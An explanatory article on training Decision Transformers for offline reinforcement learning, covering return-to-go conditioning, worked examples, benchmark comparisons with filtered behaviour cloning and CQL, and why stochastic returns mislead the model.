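# Training Decision Transformers for reinforcement learning: data, return conditioning and stability

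## How a Decision Transformer is trained and run

A Decision Transformer is a neural network that takes the episode so far and the total reward the user wants from the rest of it, and outputs the next action. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the design in *Decision Transformer* and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. It is named after the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and is trained much like them, by learning to predict the next item in existing sequences. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sequence models, which include Decision Transformers, among the major families of deep reinforcement learning.

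Reinforcement learning is the problem of learning to act from rewards. At every timestep until the episode ends, an agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. An observation that includes everything relevant is called a state. A trajectory is the record of one episode's observations, actions and rewards in order, and a policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. Most methods look for the policy with the highest total reward, averaged over many episodes. Unlike in supervised learning, where each training example includes the right answer, the agent only gets a score for the action it took.

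In their basic form, Decision Transformers learn offline, from a fixed set of trajectories that another policy or a mixture of policies, called the behaviour policy, produced earlier. An online learner instead collects its own experience by repeatedly acting and updating its policy. Offline learning suits settings where trial and error is slow or dangerous, but the learner cannot test its estimates by acting. If no trajectory contains a left turn at some junction, the data cannot correct a wrong estimate of what would happen after a left turn.

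### Rewards as inputs

The idea of feeding the reward into the network dates from 2019. Many standard methods predict how much reward each action will bring and then pick the action with the highest prediction. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving the network the desired reward as an input and having it output an action. Commands take the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any past episode can be used for training, because it shows how to get the reward it got. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) applied the same reasoning to poor trajectories, which are perfect examples for a policy meant to match their low scores.

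Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. They defined what the network should learn as a simple frequency. Take all recorded stretches that begin in state $s$, last $h$ steps and collect a total reward of $R$. The probability of action $a$ is the share of those stretches that begin with $a$:

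$$B(a \mid s, R, h) = \frac{N_a(s, R, h)}{N(s, R, h)}$$

They illustrate this with a toy environment that has four states and three possible trajectories. From the starting state, the agent takes action $a_1$ when asked for a return of 2 in one step, and $a_2$ when asked for a return of 1 in one step. When asked for a return of 1 in two steps, it takes $a_1$ again, because $a_1$ gives a reward of 2 and the only move after it gives a reward of $-1$.

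A table like this has no answer for a combination it does not contain, because both counts are zero and the fraction is undefined. Srivastava and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table, so that it could generalise to the missing entries. Experiments are needed to tell whether it does so sensibly, and *Reward-Conditioned Policies* says that policies of this kind might or might not generalise to higher returns.

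The 2019 algorithm had a partial remedy because it worked online. After each round of training, Srivastava and colleagues drew new target returns between the average return of the best episodes so far and one standard deviation above it. They ran the agent on those targets and added the results to the data, so even a target that was too high produced a new trajectory labelled with its true return. A model trained only on old recordings doesn't get this correction.

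*All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) showed that the Decision Transformer and related methods share one training objective, predicting the recorded action from the state and a command. A command with a return and a time horizon gives upside-down reinforcement learning. A command with only a return gives a reward-conditioned policy, and an empty command gives behaviour cloning, which imitates the data. The Decision Transformer drops the horizon and adds a memory of earlier steps. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most of the success of return conditioning had come from combining transformers with offline data.

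### One training step

The number that conditions the model is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current step $t$ to the last step $T$ of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Chen and colleagues applied no discount, so a reward a hundred steps away counts as much as one now. They wrote each trajectory as a sequence of tokens, three per timestep, in a fixed order:

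$$\hat{R}_1, o_1, a_1, \; \hat{R}_2, o_2, a_2, \; \hat{R}_3, o_3, a_3, \dots$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $a$ is the action. The return-to-go and the observation come before the action in the sequence because the model needs both to predict it.

To draw a training sample, the code that Chen and colleagues released for the robot tasks picks a trajectory with probability proportional to its length, then a random starting step within it. Hugging Face's tutorial *Train your first Decision Transformer* uses the same weighting, which gives every timestep roughly the same chance of being a starting point. Without it, steps from short episodes would be picked too often. The program then cuts out a window of up to $K$ timesteps from the starting step. The context length $K$ is 20 by default for the robot tasks (60 tokens in a full window) and 30 or 50 for the Atari games. If the episode ends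 before the window is full, the program pads the front with dummy entries and leaves them out of the loss. The returns-to-go still cover the rest of the episode, including any part beyond the window.

Next, the model turns each token into an embedding, a vector whose length is the same for every token (128 numbers in the default robot model). The return-to-go is a single number, so its embedding is a learned vector multiplied by that number, plus a constant vector. For Atari, a small convolutional network turns four stacked screen frames into one vector, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each possible action. Before computing embeddings, the robot code standardises the observations and divides returns by 1,000 to keep the inputs at a moderate size. The robot model adds a learned vector for the step number, called a timestep embedding, to each of a timestep's three embeddings. Attention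 has no other way to distinguish an observation at step 5 from an identical one at step 50.

The transformer processes the vectors under a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model predicts action $a_t$ at the position of observation $o_t$, so the prediction can use $\hat{R}_t$, $o_t$ and everything before them, but not $a_t$. One pass over a window produces a prediction for every timestep in it.

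The mask hides later tokens, but the return-to-go contains information about the future by design, since it includes rewards that came after the action. This is a weakness when luck decides the outcome. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) describes one such failure.

The final step is to compute the loss and update the weights. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and the cycle repeats with a new batch of windows. The loss never includes the reward the model would earn by acting.

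### A rollout, with numbers

To run the model, the user chooses a target return, which takes the place of $\hat{R}_1$. The model receives this number and the first observation and produces an action. The environment answers with a reward and a new observation. The program subtracts the reward from the target,

$$\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t - r_t,$$

appends the new tokens, discards whatever no longer fits into the context, and asks for the next action. Srivastava and colleagues had already used this subtraction in 2019.

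Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and can step left or right. The dataset holds two episodes. In the first, the agent steps right three times and collects rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The returns-to-go are 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 at the first step, 1 + 2 = 3 at the second and 2 at the third. In the second episode, the agent steps left three times and collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so the return-to-go is 1 at every step.

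Both episodes begin with the same observation and continue with opposite actions. At this first step, behaviour cloning can at best give each direction a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. When the return-to-go is placed before the observation, the loss can fall towards zero, because the recorded action is always "right" after a 3 and "left" after a 1. From the second step on, the agent's position already shows which way it is going, so the return adds no information. The return can therefore reduce the loss only where the data contain different actions in otherwise identical situations.

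Now the user asks for 3. The first input matches the recording exactly, the model goes right, and as long as it continues to do so every later input matches too. If the user asks for 10 and the model still goes right, the rewards are the same and the remaining target is not:

| Step | Action | Reward | Return-to-go in the recording | Remaining target, user asks for 3 | Remaining target, user asks for 10 |
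|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| End | | | | 0 | 7 |

With a target of 10, every input in the episode lies outside the data. The corresponding entry in the frequency table would be zero divided by zero. The network still outputs an action, because the embedding of 10 lies on the same straight line as those of 1 and 3, further out. If training has produced a rule like "the larger the number, the stronger the push to the right", the model goes right and collects 3, the highest return in the data. But the data constrain the network only at returns of 1, 2 and 3. A network that behaves the same at those returns but goes left when the target is 10 would have exactly the same training loss.

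From the start, the method allowed targets higher than any return in the data. Schmidhuber suggested, as one option, a target of twice the highest total reward ever achieved. A modest target can also move outside the range of the data during an episode. If the second step in the corridor unexpectedly gave a reward of 0, the model would reach the third step with a remaining target of 3, instead of the 2 in the recording. Negative rewards raise the remaining target because they are subtracted from it. Srivastava and colleagues had this problem on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and capped the remaining target at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

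### Optimiser settings

The usual settings come from language modelling, with little change. The values below are the defaults in the code of Chen and colleagues.

| Setting | Robot tasks | Atari | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: the learning rate climbs from near zero | over 10,000 steps, then constant | linear rise, then a slow decay | large, badly aimed updates while the weights are still close to random |
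| Gradient clipping: a cap on the length of the update direction | 0.25 | 1.0 | one unusual batch throwing the weights far off |
| Weight decay: a small pull of the weights towards zero | 0.0001 | 0.1 | large weights that fit quirks of the data |
| Dropout: random removal of some activations during training | 10% | 10% | reliance on a few activations, and memorising a small dataset |

The paper's table lists 100,000 warm-up steps for the robot tasks, which is as long as the whole training run, so the learning rate would still be rising at the end. The code's default of 10,000 is more likely to be correct, and DI-engine, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, also uses 10,000.

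All four settings affect how well the model fits the recorded actions. None of them would solve the problem in the corridor example, which is caused by information missing from the dataset.

### Parts of the network that matter for analysis

Some later cases trace a model's behaviour to individual components, so a few terms need defining. The residual stream is a vector that the transformer keeps at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back.

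Layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query computed at the current position with a key at each position the mask allows, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add a mixture of information from those positions to the current stream. Analysts separate this process into the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where a head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it writes. An MLP works on one position at a time and can combine features nonlinearly, for instance by responding only when two of them occur together.

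Joseph's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* uses this division to analyse a small Decision Transformer. The model outputs the action at the observation token, while the target return enters at a different token, and only attention moves information from one to the other. If behaviour changes with the target return, some attention head must have carried the difference to the observation token, although an MLP may process it further afterwards.

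Because every component adds to the same stream, the final vector is a sum, and so is the score (the logit) of each action:

$$\text{score}(a) = w_a \cdot x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_i w_a \cdot x_{\text{head } i} + \sum_j w_a \cdot x_{\text{MLP } j}$$

Here $w_a$ is the learned output vector for action $a$. An analyst can see how much each head or MLP contributed to the score for "forward". Adding the same amount to all scores leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so Joseph worked with differences, such as the score for "forward" minus the score for "right".

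Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, makes this sum inexact. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps activations in a steady range, which helps training. But the divisor depends on the entire vector, so if one head's output grows, the effective contributions of all the others shrink. Chen and colleagues normalised a copy of the stream before each component and left the stream itself unchanged until a final LayerNorm before the action scores. DI-engine's *decision transformer* instead normalises after each addition, which rescales the stream itself, including everything that earlier layers added. Joseph removed LayerNorm, along with the tanh functions that squash the embeddings in the Atari model, to make the sum exact.

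### Score, obedience and analysis

"Does it work?" can mean three things for such a model, and the cases that follow give different answers to each.

The simplest test of a Decision Transformer is whether it scores well when the user requests a high return. Another is whether the return it achieves matches the one requested, even when the request is low. A corridor model that always goes right passes the first test but fails the second, because it gets a perfect score even when the user requests a return of 1. A calibration curve checks the match by plotting the return achieved against the return requested over a range of targets. Joseph drew one to check that the model could imitate agents of varying quality as well as play well.

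Published evaluations often report only the score. The Atari code of Chen and colleagues runs ten episodes at a single target return per game, for example 90 in Breakout, so the results can't show whether a different target would change the model's behavior. Their robot code uses two targets, such as 3,600 and 1,800 for a one-legged hopping robot, which allows a limited comparison. Training choices can also raise the score but make the model follow its target less closely. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best trajectories in their training data and warned that the trained agent might not reliably follow requests for low returns.

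The remaining question is whether an analyst can trace the model's behaviour to specific components or directions. Scores and calibration curves can't answer this because they measure only the agent's results, so the analyst has to test the network's internals. For example, the analyst can identify an attention head that seems to keep the agent away from obstacles, disable it, and check whether the agent starts to hit them.

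## What the training data contribute in robot and Atari benchmarks

Chen and colleagues trained their 2021 models on recordings that ranged from expert control to random moves. Their scores for each type of dataset show fairly clearly when giving the model a return helps.

For the robot tasks they used D4RL, a public benchmark of recordings from simulated robots. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker have to run or hop forward, and each comes with these datasets:

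- Medium: one million timesteps from a single half-trained policy, which scores about a third as much as an expert.
- Medium-replay: everything an agent recorded while it trained up to that medium level, including its early failures.
- Medium-expert: the medium data plus one million timesteps from an expert policy.

A random policy scores 0 on D4RL's scale and an expert scores 100. The main conventional competitor, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. CQL keeps these estimates low to avoid overrating actions missing from the data. The table averages the published scores over the three robots.

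| Data | DT | BC on all data | BC on the best 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 22.9 | 60.6 | 40.5 |
| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 58.7 | not listed | 90.7 |

Behaviour cloning did as well as the Decision Transformer on the medium data but scored about 40 points less on the two mixed datasets. This fits the corridor example, where the return helped only if the data contained different actions in the same situation. One policy produced all the medium data, so its good and bad episodes probably differ mostly by chance, and the return-to-go carries little information about the next action. In the mixed datasets, strong and weak policies act differently in the same state, and the return-to-go distinguishes their actions.

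### Atari with one percent of the data

For Atari, Chen and colleagues used the replay data of DQN, an older game-playing agent that learned online. They trained on 1% of it, which is 500,000 of the 50 million transitions (single steps with their outcomes) from DQN's training. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. The ± values give the spread over three training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

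| Game | DT | DT with context length 1 | BC on all data | BC on the best 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 73.9 ± 10 | 138.9 ± 61.7 | 28.5 ± 8.2 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 13.6 ± 11.3 | 17.3 ± 14.7 | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 85.2 ± 20.0 | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.7 |

The behaviour cloning baseline used the same transformer and settings as the Decision Transformer but without the return, so comparing the two isolates the effect of return conditioning. Conditioning seems to help in Breakout, though scores for both methods vary widely across seeds. In Pong, the 21-point gain is about as large as the baseline's spread, and in Qbert there is no gain. Every method scored poorly in Seaquest. Three seeds are too few to conclude much more.

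The context-length result is much clearer. With a single timestep of context, the Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 and the Breakout score fell by almost three quarters. This is surprising at first, because each observation already stacks four frames, which show motion. Chen and colleagues suggested that earlier steps let the transformer identify which policy produced the actions. DQN played differently at different stages of its training, so its last few moves would help predict its next one. The ablation does not test that explanation against others, such as the possibility that four frames may miss relevant information.

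### Cloning only the best trajectories

If the return-to-go mainly separates good recordings from bad ones, one could discard the bad ones and imitate the rest without conditioning on return. Chen and colleagues tried this method and called it percentile behaviour cloning, though later papers call it filtered behaviour cloning (FBC).

On the medium and medium-replay data, including a small reaching task, cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7. The paper's table lists an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although its eight listed scores average 54.9. Either way, the two methods were about equal. Chen and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows the best percentage without running the trained policies, so they treated cloning as a diagnostic rather than a realistic competitor. That objection is weaker if a fixed 10% works across many datasets.

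The same filter did very poorly on Atari. The best 10% of the data amounts to only 50,000 transitions, and cloning them scored 28.5 in Breakout and 2.5 in Pong. Scores in both games rose steadily as the percentage increased, and cloning the full dataset worked best. So filtering works when enough data remain after it. When data are scarce, even mediocre play seems to be useful for training, perhaps because it teaches the network to interpret the screen images.

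Key-to-Door shows that a Decision Transformer can learn a task from a small number of successful episodes. In this gridworld, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It receives a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key earlier. Chen and colleagues trained on episodes of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time, so 1,000 episodes should contain about 30 successes.

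| Training data | DT | BC on successes only | BC on all data | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random episodes | 71.8% | 69.9% | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |

The Decision Transformer learned a good policy from random walks, but so did behavior cloning trained only on the successful episodes. Including the roughly 970 failed episodes made a difference of two percentage points with the smaller dataset and almost no difference with the larger one.

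### The case for Decision Transformers with sparse rewards

In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared the Decision Transformer with CQL and behaviour cloning more systematically, using five seeds per result. They focused especially on sparse rewards, where the agent learns how well it did only at the end of an episode. To create a sparse version of D4RL, they moved each episode's total reward to its last step and left the states and actions unchanged.

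| Benchmark | Rewards | DT | CQL | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, nine datasets | dense | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL, nine datasets | sparse | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, two tasks | dense | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, two tasks | sparse | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

Robomimic is a benchmark for robot arms, scored by the percentage of attempts that succeed. The two tasks are lifting a cube and placing a can, and the data come from an agent at various stages of training.

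The dense-reward D4RL result reverses the 2021 ranking. Chen and colleagues took their CQL scores from the original CQL paper, while Bhargava and colleagues ran CQL themselves and got much higher scores, especially on medium-replay data (78.4, compared with 40.5 in the 2021 table). Decision Transformer kept its large advantage with sparse rewards.

Moving all rewards to the end of an episode can make learning harder for CQL because it learns by bootstrapping. It moves its estimate for one step towards the reward at that step plus its own estimate for the next. A reward at the end of a long episode therefore has to pass back through a chain of estimates, and each one can introduce errors. The Decision Transformer instead receives the return-to-go, the sum of the remaining rewards, as an input at every step. Moving the rewards to the end does not change the return-to-go at the first step.

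Part of CQL's collapse may be an artefact of the benchmark, though. In the modified data, the final reward depends on everything the robot did during the episode. Two episodes can end in the same state with very different final rewards, and a value function based only on the current state cannot predict both. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledged that the modification might break the assumption that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Robomimic doesn't have that problem, because success is visible in the final state, but CQL did badly there with dense rewards too.

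They also varied data quality directly by training on the best or worst X% of the trajectories with dense rewards. When they started from the best trajectories, CQL peaked with about 5% of the data and the Decision Transformer with about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes hurt CQL and badly hurt behaviour cloning, but it never lowered the Decision Transformer's score. When they started from the worst trajectories in the medium-replay set and added better ones, the Decision Transformer improved 33% faster than CQL on average. On Atari, five times as much data raised the Decision Transformer's average score 2.5-fold.

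The Decision Transformer looks like a safe choice for messy data when compared with behaviour cloning trained on all the data, good and bad, as in the main comparison. Filtering out the bad data was the obvious fix, and it had already worked with delayed rewards in the 2021 paper. On Hopper's medium-expert data, for instance, filtered cloning scored 102.6, the Decision Transformer 107.3 and CQL 9.0.

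### The 2025 re-examination

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added the missing baseline, behavior cloning on filtered data. They closely followed the set-up of Bhargava and colleagues, again with five seeds. They kept the top 10% of trajectories for the sparse version of D4RL and only the successful ones for Robomimic, then cloned the remaining data with a standalone MLP that sees only the current state. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the same filtered data.

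| D4RL dataset, sparse rewards | DT | FBC | DT on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.65 ± 1.05 | 43.51 ± 1.35 | 42.17 ± 1.96 |
| Hopper medium | 73.40 ± 11.92 | 61.12 ± 10.13 | 63.23 ± 12.28 |
| Walker medium | 73.28 ± 11.65 | 77.66 ± 9.61 | 75.24 ± 13.60 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 39.45 ± 2.43 | 41.83 ± 2.44 | 33.70 ± 7.79 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 71.59 ± 10.18 | 93.53 ± 8.05 | 82.74 ± 13.33 |
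| Walker medium-replay | 65.20 ± 14.31 | 72.69 ± 19.54 | 65.10 ± 17.58 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 93.66 ± 1.01 | 92.99 ± 0.98 | 78.24 ± 20.39 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 111.37 ± 1.02 | 111.46 ± 0.83 | 106.52 ± 13.28 |
| Walker medium-expert | 107.90 ± 0.98 | 109.21 ± 0.29 | 109.21 ± 0.51 |
| Average | 75.39 | 78.22 | 72.90 |

Filtered behaviour cloning scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine datasets and on average, with about a third of the training time and half the parameters. Omori and colleagues concluded from this that the Decision Transformer is not preferable for sparse rewards, and they asked whether it is ever preferable for robot tasks in which the model receives the raw state.

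The evidence that filtered cloning is better than the Decision Transformer is weaker than its seven wins in nine comparisons suggest. One of those wins is by 0.09 points, and in six of the nine comparisons the gap is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. Most of the overall lead comes from Hopper medium-replay. Without that dataset, filtered cloning averages 76.3 and the Decision Transformer 75.9. A fair reading is that the two methods tie on performance and that filtered cloning needs much less compute.

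There is good reason to expect the Decision Transformer and filtered cloning to tie on Robomimic. The return-to-go there is 1 at every step of a successful episode and 0 at every step of a failed one. When the user asks for 1, both counts in the frequency table that the model approximates include only successful episodes, so the resulting action probabilities are the same ones that filtered cloning learns. Omori and colleagues likewise argued that with sparse rewards, the return only marks which trajectories are good. Failed episodes can still help the Decision Transformer indirectly, because the same weights process all the data, but they don't change the probabilities it is trying to approximate. The same reasoning applies to Key-to-Door.

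The Robomimic scores are weak evidence for ranking the methods. The Decision Transformer averaged a success rate of 0.86, filtered cloning 0.89 and the Decision Transformer on filtered data 0.91. These are the best evaluations during training, so they favour methods whose scores fluctuate more. Each evaluation used 50 rollouts, which at a success rate near 0.88 gives a standard error of about 0.05 from sampling alone.

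Two of the settings matter more. The context length on Robomimic was 1, as it had been for Bhargava and colleagues, so the model received only the current return and the current state. The experiment therefore did not test memory, the main thing a transformer adds. The list of settings also gives a target return of 120 for Robomimic, although a success there has a return of 1 and the paper's text describes 1 as the natural choice. If the model received 120 without rescaling, its target was far outside the training data, and the comparison was somewhat unfair to it.

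#### What the poor trajectories contributed

Removing low-scoring trajectories lowered the Decision Transformer's D4RL average from 75.39 to 72.90, as the last column shows, with lower scores on six of the nine datasets. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, its score fell by 15 points and its standard deviation rose from 1 to 20, so at least some of the runs must have scored very poorly. Omori and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the model can learn from both high-quality and low-quality trajectories.

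That is plausible, and it agrees with the Atari results, but filtering also removed 90% of the trajectories. Bhargava and colleagues had found, in tests with dense rewards, that the Decision Transformer needs about 20% of the best data to reach its peak, so a model trained on 10% might fall short because it has too little data. A control with as many trajectories as the full dataset, all of them good, would separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The target return could also have contributed. Omori and colleagues list one target per robot (6,000 for HalfCheetah, for example), but filtering changes which returns the model has seen, so a target that suited the full data may have suited the filtered data less well.

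The effect also varies. Filtering raised the Decision Transformer's score by 11 points on Hopper medium-replay and did not hurt its performance on Robomimic. So the evidence that the model makes good use of poor trajectories is suggestive at best.

### Whether the transformer is needed

Filtered cloning removes both the return and the transformer, whereas *RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning; Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) removed only the transformer. It trained a two-layer MLP on the current state with the desired outcome appended. The outcome was either a return, averaged over the remaining steps, or a goal such as a location in a maze. Across several suites of simulated robot and navigation tasks, this network was competitive with Decision Transformers and value-based methods.

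The method needed careful tuning. Larger networks than usual worked best on some tasks, which Emmons and colleagues attributed to a conditional policy having to represent the behaviour for every outcome, not just good behaviour. The right amount of regularisation depended on the data. Dropout helped on a small set of human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen but hurt on Hopper medium-expert, a large dataset generated by only two policies. The method performed comparatively poorly on data from random policies.

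The MLP's best-known success came in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal by combining parts of recorded routes. It beat all the value-based methods in the comparison. But it received the goal's location as an input, which provides more information than a return alone and assumes that the user knows how the reward works.

These results are consistent with the Atari ablation. Emmons and colleagues used tasks whose observations describe the full state directly, so a model gains little from seeing the history. Chen and colleagues used screen images and data from a mixture of many policies, and history mattered more than the return. They also tried an MLP with one step of context as their Atari cloning baseline, and it performed worse than the transformer. The transformer is therefore hard to justify on D4RL's locomotion tasks, which are the ones most people test it on.

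Plain Decision Transformers are no longer competitive with the best methods on these benchmarks either. In the ablations of *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026), adding a critic, a network that estimates how good an action is, raised the plain model's scores by 1.5 to 10.5 points on the six medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. The largest gain, from 82.7 to 93.2, was on Hopper medium-replay, the same dataset where filtered cloning won by a wide margin.

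### Data for a model that should follow its target

All of these comparisons measure only how high a policy scores. A filtered cloning policy doesn't take a target return, so a user can't ask it for half its usual return. If the user wants a model that follows a range of targets, the poor trajectories are also useful for teaching it the lower ones, but the benchmark scores don't measure this.

If we delete the low-scoring episode from the corridor example, the remaining data contain only steps to the right. This single good episode is enough for the model to learn to go right and earn the maximum of 3 when the user asks for 3. The model will most likely also go right when the user asks for 1, because the data no longer include an episode with a return of 1. Asking for a return selects among behaviours in the data, so there is nothing to select when the data contain only one behaviour.

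Real datasets fall somewhere between these extremes, and Su, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, measured the effect of changing the mixture. They trained a Decision Transformer to switch the traffic lights along an emergency vehicle's route through a simulated grid of 16 intersections. The target return controls whether the lights favour the emergency vehicle (high) or other traffic (low). As the target fell across seven settings, the emergency vehicle's travel time rose from 72.4 to 138.2 seconds, and the average delay for other vehicles dropped from 16.8 to 5.4 seconds.

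The dataset had 5,000 episodes. In 70% of them, an expert rule forced the lights to green for the approaching vehicle. Another 15% came from random actions, and the last 15% from a noisy version of the expert that acted randomly 30% of the time. Su and colleagues then trained the same model on other mixtures:

| Expert episodes | Random and noisy-expert episodes, in equal parts | Emergency travel time (s) | Delay per other vehicle (s) |
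|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 118.5 | 14.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 96.2 | 12.4 |
| 70% | 30% | 88.6 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 91.4 | 11.7 |
| 30% | 70% | 98.7 | 12.5 |
| none | 100% | 126.3 | 15.2 |

Training on pure expert data gave almost the worst result. A 10% share of lower-quality data cut the travel time by 22 seconds, but too much of it increased the time again. The expert-only model had a longer travel time than one trained on the full mixture without returns (112.3 seconds). It also had a lower training loss than the full model, so the loss alone would have been misleading.

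Su and colleagues say this happens because a model trained without a broad range of returns can't distinguish high-return strategies from low-return ones. That explains a loss of control, but not the whole loss of speed. The greedy rule that appears to have served as the expert takes 98.7 seconds on its own, so a model that copied it should have taken about as long. The choice of target return may explain the difference. The result of 88.6 seconds came from a target of 0, while the paper gives the expert's returns as about −200. If the expert-only model also ran with a target of 0, that input was outside its training data, and the data didn't show how behaviour changes with the return. The mixture included returns from −1,500 to −200, so the model trained on it could at least extrapolate. Running the expert-only model with a target of −200 would test this, but the paper does not report such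 a run.

These numbers should be treated with some caution. Most of the targets in the sweep, which go up to 100, lie above the stated range of returns in the data. The reward formula pays one point per metre driven, so a typical completed route of 1,800 metres should bring a large positive return, which fits neither the targets nor the stated returns. The winning time of 88.6 seconds is also below the 120 seconds that Su and colleagues call a theoretical lower bound for an average route, a discrepancy they attribute to routes of varying length. They averaged over 100 test episodes but mention no repeated training runs, so the small difference between the 70% and 50% mixtures may be due to chance. The collapse at both ends of the table is more credible because it is large.

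To keep the expert episodes from dominating, they sorted the episodes into quartiles by return and drew 16 from each for every batch of 64. If these quartiles are groups of equal size, as the word normally implies, every episode is still equally likely to be drawn, and the average batch is still 70% expert. The scheme only makes the mixture vary less from batch to batch. Changing the average mixture would require dividing the range of returns into equal intervals or giving rare returns more weight.

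Training data need to include good examples, even when they cover a wide range of quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists as basic weaknesses of these supervised methods that they do poorly when the data lack high-return behaviour and when the task requires combining fragments of different trajectories (stitching).

The same chapter of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with stable training, but stability helps little if the data contain no good behavior to imitate. In the traffic study, replacing the greedy rule with a stronger expert cut the travel time from 88.6 to 83.2 seconds in a preliminary run.

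The balance between quality and coverage depends partly on which samples the model trains on. *E$^2$DT* (2026) tested this on a simulated assembly task in which a robot fits a nut, with a short alignment phase that is rare in the data but decisive. Choosing training windows by quality alone concentrated the model on a few high-return situations and left others uncovered. Choosing them for diversity alone kept the coverage but made too little use of the best samples, and learning was slower. The full method scored each window for quality and penalised similarity within the batch, and it learned faster and more robustly than either alternative.

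## When asking for a high return misleads the model

The robot and Atari benchmarks are nearly deterministic, so the same actions from the same state lead to almost the same result. A high return in such data is good evidence that the actions were good. In a card game, or a phone network whose users move around, an episode can also score well by luck, and the return-to-go of a single episode doesn't show whether the score came from good actions or luck.

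### What the model learns, by Bayes' rule

With unlimited data and a large enough network, a return-conditioned model learns the frequency table from 2019. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) rewrote the table in a form that shows where luck affects it.

Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(R \mid s, a)$ the chance that the return is $R$ after that action. Of all recorded visits to $s$, a share $\beta(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s, a)$ has both the action and the return. Dividing by the share that has the return gives Bayes' rule:

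$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

The model scales each action's probability under the behaviour policy up or down by how much more or less often than usual the action led to $R$. For a Decision Transformer, $s$ includes the visible history. For continuous returns, densities replace the probabilities, as in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The formula does not include an action's average return.

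In a simple example, an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. The behaviour policy chose each action half the time.

| Target | Chance with the safe action | Chance with the risky action | What the model does | Average return achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
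| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | always risky: 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | always safe: 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.9 | always risky: 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.45 = 1 | −0.4 |

Asking for a return of 5 gives the same policy as asking for −1. Plain behaviour cloning would average 0.3, so asking for the best recorded return is worse than not asking for any return. More data would not help, because the table already uses the exact probabilities.

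Filtered cloning has the same problem. The best 5% of these episodes are all winning gambles, so a policy that clones them always gambles. The 10% filter, which did so well on the robots, keeps equal numbers of winning gambles and safe choices here, so the cloned policy averages 0.3, no better than cloning everything. Cloning the best 50% would average 0.86.

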